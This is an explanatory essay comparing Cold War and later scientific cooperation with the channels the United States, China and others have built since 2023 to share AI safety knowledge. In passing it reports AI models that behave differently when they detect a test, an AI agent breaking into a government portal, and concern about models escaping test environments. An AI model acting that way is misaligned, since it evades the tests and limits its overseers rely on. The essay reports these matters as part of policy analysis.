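In May 1972 President Nixon and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, agreed to dock an American Apollo spacecraft with a Soviet Soyuz. An explosion had crippled Apollo 13 two years earlier, and spacecraft that could dock might one day rescue each other's crews. The two teams, led by Glynn Lunney and Konstantin Bushuyev, had to join two very different spacecraft. Apollo's crew breathed pure oxygen at about a third of normal air pressure, while Soyuz carried ordinary air, so a cosmonaut who crossed over directly could have got the bends. The engineers added an airlock between the ships. They also designed a docking mechanism with two matching halves, so that neither country's ship had to be the passive one.

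American astronauts would be entering a Soviet ship, so NASA needed to know how such ships had failed. In 1971 a valve on Soyuz 11 opened too early and three cosmonauts suffocated. Soviet engineers explained the accident to NASA, and when a Soyuz launch failed in April 1975, they told the Americans within days. Senator William Proxmire still doubted that the Soviets could run the mission safely, and other critics thought the United States was giving away technology. The two ships docked on 17 July 1975, and their commanders, Thomas Stafford and Alexei Leonov, shook hands. But a planned follow-up never took place, and President Reagan let the space agreement lapse in 1982 in response to martial law in Poland.

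In 1993 the United States invited Russia to join what became the International Space Station, partly to stop unemployed Russian rocket engineers from working for hostile states. Crews have lived there since November 2000. Neither side could easily run the station alone, because the Russian section has the main engines that keep it in orbit and the American section supplies much of the power.

After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, NASA suspended most of its contacts with Russia but exempted the International Space Station. The Americans had retired their space shuttle and relied on Russian rockets to reach it. Dmitry Rogozin, the Russian deputy prime minister responsible for space, suggested they try a trampoline. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Rogozin, by then head of the Russian space agency, asked who would stop the station from falling on the United States or Europe if cooperation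 ended. Yet that July the two agencies agreed to carry each other's crew members, and by October each had done so. Russia later agreed to remain in the station partnership until 2028.

Sharing a space station hasn't guaranteed openness about failures. In August 2018 the crew found that a docked Soyuz was leaking air through a small hole. Rogozin said a year later that Russia knew the cause but wouldn't reveal it, and NASA's head, Jim Bridenstine, said the Russians had told him nothing. In 2021 TASS, a Russian state news agency, published an anonymous claim that an American astronaut had drilled the hole, which NASA rejected. Soviet engineers had been more open in the 1970s, perhaps because NASA could have refused to launch then, whereas in 2018 it already had astronauts in orbit and no other way to bring them home.

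### NASA and China

Congress barred NASA in 2011 from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China and has renewed the restriction every year. Frank Wolf, the Republican congressman behind it, cited Chinese spying and human rights abuses. NASA can now make exceptions if it certifies, after consulting the FBI, that the work poses no risk of transferring sensitive technology and involves no official known to have taken part in such abuses.

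In 2013 the organisers of an astronomy conference at a NASA centre in California turned away Chinese researchers, and several American astronomers announced a boycott. Wolf told NASA that his law restricted dealings with the Chinese government and didn't require excluding individuals from a conference. NASA reversed the decision. The organisers had gone further than the law required, as NeurIPS later did with its sanctions rule.

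The restriction may have protected some technology, but it didn't stop China's space programme. China finished its own space station in 2022 and has brought back samples from the far side of the Moon. The two countries still share some safety information. In 2021 NASA obtained orbital data for a Chinese probe at Mars to avoid a collision with its own spacecraft. In 2025 a NASA official said that China's space agency had, for the first time, contacted NASA about a possible collision between satellites and offered to move its own. Such a warning reveals little more than a satellite's position and planned movements, and a collision would scatter debris that endangers both countries' spacecraft.

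### The 1979 science agreement

In July 1978 Frank Press, President Carter's science adviser, called the White House from Beijing because Deng Xiaoping wanted to know whether China could send 5,000 students to the United States. Carter told Press to say that China could send 100,000. Carter and Deng signed an agreement on science and technology in Washington on 31 January 1979, when both regarded the Soviet Union as a threat.

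One of the best-known results came from a study of nearly 250,000 Chinese women in the 1990s. In the north, women who took folic acid before and during early pregnancy had about 1 baby with a neural tube defect, such as spina bifida, per 1,000 pregnancies, compared with 4.8 among those who didn't. American health officials had already recommended folic acid in 1992, so the Quincy Institute is too generous in crediting the programme with its worldwide spread. But the study showed how well folic acid worked in a large, ordinary population.

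In 2023 a group of Republicans in Congress urged the State Department not to renew the agreement. One of their examples was a 2018 joint project that used weather balloons, which looked bad because the US Air Force had shot down a Chinese spy balloon a few months earlier. The example was weak evidence, since weather services around the world launch such balloons every day. A House committee's 2024 report alleged more broadly that academic cooperation hid "a sophisticated system for transferring critical U.S. technologies" to China. That worry is much more reasonable for aerospace than for earthquake research.

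The agreement lapsed in August 2024, although the Quincy Institute says the two countries have renewed it continuously. They signed a new version that December and backdated it. According to the State Department, the new version covers only basic research and excludes critical and emerging technologies, a category that includes AI. It newly requires the countries to give each other's researchers comparable access, share data from joint projects and set up a binding way to settle disputes. Quincy's researchers propose building on the agreement with lists of permitted, restricted and forbidden subjects, and they suggest that AI ethics could be permitted.

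Joint American-Chinese papers in all fields fell from about 55,000 in 2017 to 45,000 in 2022 while the agreement was in force, so a treaty alone doesn't protect exchange. Over a decade, joint work on seismic imaging grew by 42%, while joint work on "advanced neural network applications" fell by 54%. The latter is a single AI topic, and some of its researchers may have moved to newer ones.

The agreement didn't guarantee early warnings either. By the time the coronavirus appeared in Wuhan, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had cut its staff in China from about 47 to 14. On 11 January 2020 Zhang Yongzhen, a virologist in Shanghai, let an Australian colleague publish the virus's genetic sequence online, although Beijing had told laboratories not to release such information. Vaccine developers started work almost immediately. The authorities closed Zhang's laboratory for "rectification"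 on 12 January.

### CERN's break with Russia

Soviet physicists began working with CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in the 1960s and continued through the Soviet invasions of Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan. CERN publishes its results, so there was little to leak. But after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the teams at CERN's main collider couldn't agree on how to name Russian institutes, and for roughly a year they posted papers without lists of authors. The member governments decided not to renew CERN's agreement with Russia, and the cooperation ended on 30 November 2024, affecting about 500 scientists at Russian institutes.

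CERN's governments broke with Russian institutes to condemn the war, not because of espionage or dislike of Russians. Russian physicists employed elsewhere could stay. CERN also kept its agreement with an international institute at Dubna, near Moscow, despite Ukrainian objections. Some physicists in Western Europe opposed the break because they thought scientific ties should keep communication open in wartime. Ukrainian physicists had a strong reply, since some of the Russian institutes' leaders had publicly supported the invasion.

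| Case | Shared danger or benefit | What could leak | Political protection | Main objections | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polio | Paralysed children | Methods useful for biological weapons | State Department, Mikoyan | An American plot; false Soviet data | A vaccine for the whole world |
| Smallpox | Imported outbreaks, cost of vaccination | Virus strains, freeze-drying | Soviet government, later Johnson | Mostly cost | Eradication, and a secret weapon |
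| Apollo-Soyuz | Rescue in orbit | Spacecraft technology | Nixon, Kosygin | Unsafe Soviet ships; lost technology | Success, then a lapse in 1982 |
| Space station | Crews' lives, shared costs | Rocket technology | Both governments | Russians mocked American dependence | Survived 2014 and 2022 |
| NASA and China | Avoiding collisions | Missile and spacecraft technology | Very little in Congress | Spying, human rights abuses | Barred, with narrow exceptions |
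| US-China science agreement | Health, earthquakes, research | Industrial and military technology | Carter, Deng | A cover for taking technology | Narrower since 2024 |
| CERN and Russia | Basic physics, shared costs | Very little | Too little after 2022 | Russia's invasion of Ukraine | Ended in 2024 |

### The cases people forget

The polio and smallpox collaborations are famous because they succeeded, so they are a biased sample. Hotez (2017), in *Russian–United States vaccine science diplomacy*, uses both to argue for new American-Russian vaccine projects, but a fair estimate of such projects' chances would also have to count the failures. Hilary Koprowski, Sabin's Polish-born American competitor, tested his own live vaccine on more than 7 million children in Poland. According to Vargha, Poland went back to Salk's vaccine in 1961 after polio cases increased. CSIS counts seven attempts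 to eradicate a human disease, and only the smallpox campaign has succeeded.

Projects that never began are even easier to overlook. The American government rejected some 600 passport applications on political grounds in the 1950s, and many American scientists had trouble travelling. Salk also had an invitation to the Soviet Union in 1956 but did not go. His son said that Salk's wife was tired of his absences. Scientific American suggests that Salk, whose left-wing past had already attracted the FBI's attention, may have feared how the trip would look. If so, fear of political suspicion helped keep him out of one of the most celebrated cases of Cold War cooperation.

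Finding a powerful patron behind every success therefore proves little, because many failed projects may have had one too. Comparing projects that went through the same crisis is more informative. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, cooperation continued on the space station and on the ITER fusion project, for which Russia makes essential parts. CERN ended its cooperation with Russia, and the European Space Agency abandoned a joint Mars mission months before launch. CERN could replace Russia's contribution and the Mars rover could wait on the ground, but the station would have been in danger without Russian engines. Mutual dependence is probably the best explanation, although four cases can't prove it. The politics also differed, since European governments controlled CERN and the Mars mission, while Washington led on the station.

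Each of the other failures lacked something different. Nobody could inspect the laboratories where Soviet scientists worked on smallpox, and Russia had no enforceable duty to explain the hole in its Soyuz. The Soviet threat had brought the United States and China together, and their 1979 agreement lost much of its political support after that threat disappeared. NASA and China had no joint spacecraft to protect when Congress restricted their cooperation in 2011.

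American and Chinese AI companies don't depend on each other as the station's partners do, since each can build models without the other's consent. Cooperation between them would be about as easy to end as CERN's work with Russia. The satellite warnings are a more promising model for reporting AI incidents, because either side can send a warning without a joint project.

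## Channels for exchanging AI safety knowledge since 2023

Since 2023, governments and scientists have opened several channels that countries could use to warn each other about AI failures or explain how to prevent them. They have mostly used these channels to share opinions and summaries of published research. Countries have also shared test methods and results, but mainly with allies.

### Bletchley and the later summits

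In November 2023 Britain held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Liz Truss, a former prime minister, wanted the government to withdraw China's invitation, but China's vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, attended. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, signed the Bletchley Declaration along with the European Union. The signatories warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks.

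The Bletchley Declaration, which China signed at the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, identified dangers from AI but did not oblige its signatories to share anything. On the summit's second day, a smaller group of governments and companies, which did not include China, agreed that governments should help test new models before release.

China attended the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, but didn't sign the ministers' statement. It did sign the statement at the Paris summit in February 2025, while the United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety.

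### The network of safety institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The network lets professional model testers compare their methods directly.

In the first joint exercise, testers from the United States, Britain and Singapore ran the same tests on Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. They found that small differences in how each institute set up a test could change the score, which they could hardly have learned from each other's papers. In the second exercise, members tested two open models in ten languages, including Mandarin, Cantonese and Farsi. The safeguards were generally slightly weaker in languages other than English. A third exercise, in July 2025, covered AI agents, including whether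 they leak sensitive information or help with fraud.

The members exchanged knowledge through this testing and published the results. Chinese engineers can read them but can't ask the testers why two institutes got different scores for the same model.

China had no government institute that could have joined the AI safety institute network when it began. In February 2025 China presented CnAISDA as its counterpart to the other countries' institutes, but the country has stayed outside the network. Admitting China would mean showing a rival how the members test. The members also increasingly cooperate on guarding technology. On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies and supply chains, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. Six of those ten countries helped found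 the network.

The word "safety" has almost disappeared from the names of the institutes and their network. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American institute became CAISI that June. In December the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new names probably made it easier for the Trump administration to keep taking part. The British and American institutes were still testing models together in 2026, so a nationalist government can evidently exchange safety knowledge with an ally.

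### Two scientific panels

The Bletchley summit also led to a regular review of the evidence, now called the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, chairs it. Around 100 experts contribute, and about 30 countries, including China, nominate advisers. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Time magazine reported that the United States, which had backed the first, declined to back the second.

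The second edition reports that models increasingly distinguish between tests and real use. A Chinese regulator who reads this learns that a good test score may be less reliable than it seems. But Bengio and his colleagues depend on published research, so they can't warn anyone about failures that companies haven't disclosed.

The UN General Assembly set up a second panel in August 2025. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and report once a year on the risks, opportunities and effects of non-military AI. The assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. An American diplomat called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Two Americans nevertheless sit on it, as do two Chinese experts.

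Beijing wants the UN to have the central role in governing AI, a position Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun repeated in September 2026, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. This position also suits China's interests, because every country has one vote in the General Assembly, where China can expect more support than in a group made up largely of American allies. National advantage may explain both China's enthusiasm for the UN panel and American opposition to it.

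### Scientists who meet without their governments

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are the best-known unofficial talks on the subject. Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University convened the first meeting in England in October 2023. Scientists and governance experts from China, North America and Europe met again in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai over the next two years.

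Participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety agreed on five "red lines" in Beijing in March 2024. No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Nor should any system seek undue power, substantially help anyone build weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious losses, or consistently mislead its makers about whether it could do any of these things.

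In Venice in September 2024, participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety called for each country to set up an authority that could detect and respond to AI incidents within its borders. They wanted these authorities to work out together what to do if a model crossed a red line. In Shanghai in July 2025, participants asked governments to agree on red lines that others can verify and to require developers to provide evidence that a model is safe before releasing it.

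There is little evidence that any government adopted these proposals because of the dialogues. No country has made the five red lines law. Two months after the Beijing meeting, AI companies promised in Seoul to define the levels of risk they would consider intolerable. This is a similar idea, but some American companies had already published such policies in 2023. European officials published a code of practice in 2025 that asks developers to assess several of the same dangers. Bengio helped lead the drafting and may have brought ideas from the dialogues, though he had held many of them before the dialogues began. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who chairs an expert committee on AI governance for the Chinese government, has also taken part in the dialogues, which gives the scientists a way to reach officials in Beijing.

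The dialogues have produced more agreement about dangers than knowledge of how to prevent them. The fourth red line, for example, is that AI agents shouldn't attack other people's computers. Companies presumably knew this already, and the red line doesn't include a method for preventing such attacks. Still, the participants now know whom to call in the other country.

Private talks may have gone further. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that people from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had met Chinese experts in Geneva twice during the previous year. Outsiders can't tell whether the participants learned anything useful.

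### From Geneva to Washington

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in California in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI, and delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, who later joined Anthropic, and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement and announced no second round.

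Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024 and agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Experts from Brookings and Tsinghua had been discussing military AI in an unofficial dialogue since 2019, and their talks may have helped make the agreement possible. Both governments included the commitment in their published accounts of the meeting. Neither explained how the other could check that it was keeping the commitment or disclosed anything about how its nuclear forces use AI.

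Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists better communication about AI risks among the results of the first two meetings. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026), published during Xi's visit to Washington, reported that the two countries had just held their first AI dialogue, though the Geneva meeting was more than two years earlier.

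At the end of the Washington summit, the US and Chinese governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also promised to speed up work on crisis communication between their militaries. The White House calls the accompanying talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese Foreign Ministry calls them the China-US AI Dialogue. American officials described the talks planned for November as the first round, but the Chinese ministry called them the next exchange.

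The names could cause trouble later. No company has yet built superintelligence as researchers usually define it, so if the channel covered only that, no incident so far would qualify. American officials clearly mean something broader, but a government that wanted to avoid reporting an embarrassing failure could use the narrower definition as an excuse.

### What the incident channel still lacks

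The governments have agreed on a channel but haven't said publicly what would prompt either to use it. Experts who spoke to VOA gave different answers. Paul Triolo thought a likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to an online system in either country. Kyle Chan expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If an agent broke into a Chinese statistics portal, as one did into Australia's Medicare portal, a warning would be required under Triolo's threshold but probably not under Chan's.

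A low threshold gives earlier warnings, but officials would have to sort through many minor ones. A high threshold is easier to agree on because it spares both governments embarrassment. But the first message might then arrive after the hospital had shut down, when its staff would already know something was wrong.

Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks using AI. The channel is much better suited to accidents, because a government that reports one admits carelessness, while reporting a deliberate attack from its own territory may mean admitting aggression or accusing its own citizens of a crime. Sisson thinks anything that affects nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

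Neither the US nor the Chinese government can pass on what its own companies haven't told it. Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's reporting law takes effect in January 2027. Both laws require developers to report to the state, not the federal government. Much of California's definition of a critical safety incident depends on death or injury, so a developer might not have to report a break-in that hurt nobody. Since November 2025, China has required operators of computer networks to report serious cyber incidents within hours. That rule would cover an AI agent's attack on a Chinese company better than a near-failure inside a Chinese AI laboratory.

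The channel also needs people who can understand the messages. Triolo suggested technical staff at the existing safety institutes or at new regulators. He thought the channel could stay useful when relations were tense, but would last only if both sides protected sensitive information. A useful warning may, for example, describe an unpatched security hole.

At a Brookings event in October, Chan proposed starting with "selective sharing", according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). The two sides would first exchange limited information about worrying incidents, some of it already public, and share more over time. Discussing a public incident would convey little new information, but it would show whether an official in one capital can get a prompt answer from the other. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested technical exchanges on how to build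 a test environment that a model can't escape, and on how to test models that behave differently when they detect a test.

James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China for the United States, said at the same event that arms control was the wrong framework for now, because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data for such negotiations. He preferred standards and guidelines. His position is compatible with an incident channel, since a government can report a failure without promising to limit anything.

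### What officials promised in November

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing models before release, and also mentioned practices for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times. Such an exchange would go beyond the incident channel, because engineers could use a testing method before anything went wrong. But Bessent named no method, institute or date.

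Secretary of State Marco Rubio was more guarded on the same day. According to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026), he confirmed that the two sides had talked "at a technical level" and heard each other's perspectives, but said there was nothing to announce. The two statements are compatible, and together they suggest that specialists had exchanged views by then, but had not shared any methods that either government was ready to acknowledge.

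It isn't clear whether the dialogue held its planned November session. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University had told VOA that the most realistic goal was to start talking about how each country sees the risks. Press coverage of the Shenzhen summit dealt mostly with what the two presidents told each other.

### Two accounts of the Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account, Trump also called for cooperation on superintelligence, but the account describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI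 Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

On the American side, Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The same day, Trump told reporters that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He did not say what the guardrails would contain or when the two countries would negotiate them.

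| Subject | American officials | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety in general | "Joint guardrails", still to come | More communication and coordination |
| Military AI | A human involved in major operations | AI under human control, with no mention of military limits |
| Exchange of testing methods | Expected by Bessent on 10 November | No specific mechanism |

The most striking difference concerns the military agreement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks mentions it. Centrum.cz's Czech report, *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, notes that the Chinese account doesn't mention specific limits on military systems. In 2024, both governments had published the narrower promise about nuclear weapons. Xi's general statement about human control is consistent with Bessent's account but doesn't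 confirm it.

Bessent's wording also leaves room for dispute. He said first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", then that AI shouldn't act autonomously in "major military actions". An automated system that shoots down incoming missiles might break the first rule but not the second. At the end of November, TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government had explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

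On the day of the meeting, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the presidents had agreed to establish "minimum guardrails". Neither the Chinese account nor Bessent's interview supports that phrase. Trump's remark the next day comes closest, but he was referring to guardrails that he and Xi would write in the future. The claim is accurate only as a description of what they intended to do, and there is no published rule that companies in either country must follow.

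### Chip controls in the same week

Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department released a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting large amounts of American computing power abroad. Earlier controls covered chip sales to China but were less clear about whether a company in Beijing could rent the same chips in a Malaysian data centre. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company based in China or another restricted country. They also need one to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, although recipients with American headquarters are exempt if they report monthly. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gave 19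 November, the day of the summit, as the rule's expected effective date.

The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An Nvidia H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, or roughly 15,800 units. The limit is therefore about 758 H100s, close to the 750 reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). On the 16-bit numbers common in training, each chip does about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 750 chips would need more than four years for a training run of 10²⁶ calculations, but they are plenty for running safety tests on an existing model.

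The rule in principle restricts capability and leaves room for safety research, but it may still discourage some of that research. Data centres must check who owns their customers, and if this information is withheld, the government presumes that the chip supplier knows of a forbidden use. A cautious operator in Singapore may find it simpler to turn away a small Chinese safety team than to prove that the team and its parent company are under the limit.

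WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department described the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Bessent therefore ran one of the departments behind the new restrictions while promoting an exchange of testing methods with China. In the CNBC interview he also called an American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. People who favour sharing safety knowledge while guarding capability would see no contradiction. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rule, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The restrictions didn't stop the leaders from talking, and Xi called for coordination on AI safety three days after the rule's release.

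Trump told the other APEC leaders on 19 November that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). He announced joint guardrails with Xi the next day. Most likely, he objects to rules made by international bodies but not to a bargain between two presidents. If so, the incident channel has a better chance under Trump than the UN panel does, and smaller countries will have little say in the channel.

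### Whether anything is being exchanged

Nationalist leaders have not prevented talks between the United States and China. Trump and Xi set up an incident channel and planned regular meetings, whereas the Geneva talks under Biden never reached a second round. Leaders known for putting their own country first may find it easier to deal with a rival, because fewer people at home will accuse them of weakness. But there is no public record of either government giving the other a test method, an unpublished result or a confidential incident report.

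The governments may have exchanged information without leaving a public record, since a confidential channel works only if its contents stay confidential. They could still publish how many warnings each sent in a year, how long after discovery the warnings were sent, and which office receives them. If they sent none in a year when the press reported several serious incidents, they have set up the channel but are not using it.

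Changes in what engineers do would be much stronger evidence that countries are sharing safety knowledge than a new joint statement about human control. For example, CAISI might begin to test for a failure that Chinese engineers had reported, or a Chinese company might close a security hole after an American warning and later say so. Either would show that one side had sent knowledge that the other lacked and could use. Repeated meetings of the same technical staff would also be more encouraging than a statement, because diplomats can exchange views indefinitely without anyone running a test.

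The talks also depend heavily on Trump and Xi personally. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", but Trump has about two years left in office. Democrats won control of Congress in November's elections, and a Crisis Group analyst quoted in The Straits Times said they are signalling that they will push for stricter chip controls. A channel with its own staff, procedures and budget would be more likely to survive a change of president.

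Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they could publish a threshold for warnings and name the offices responsible. Their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. If it lapses, or if China retaliates over the chip rule, the governments will have to decide whether to keep the incident channel open. A warning sent during such a dispute would be better evidence that the two countries are exchanging safety knowledge than one sent while the presidents are on good terms.
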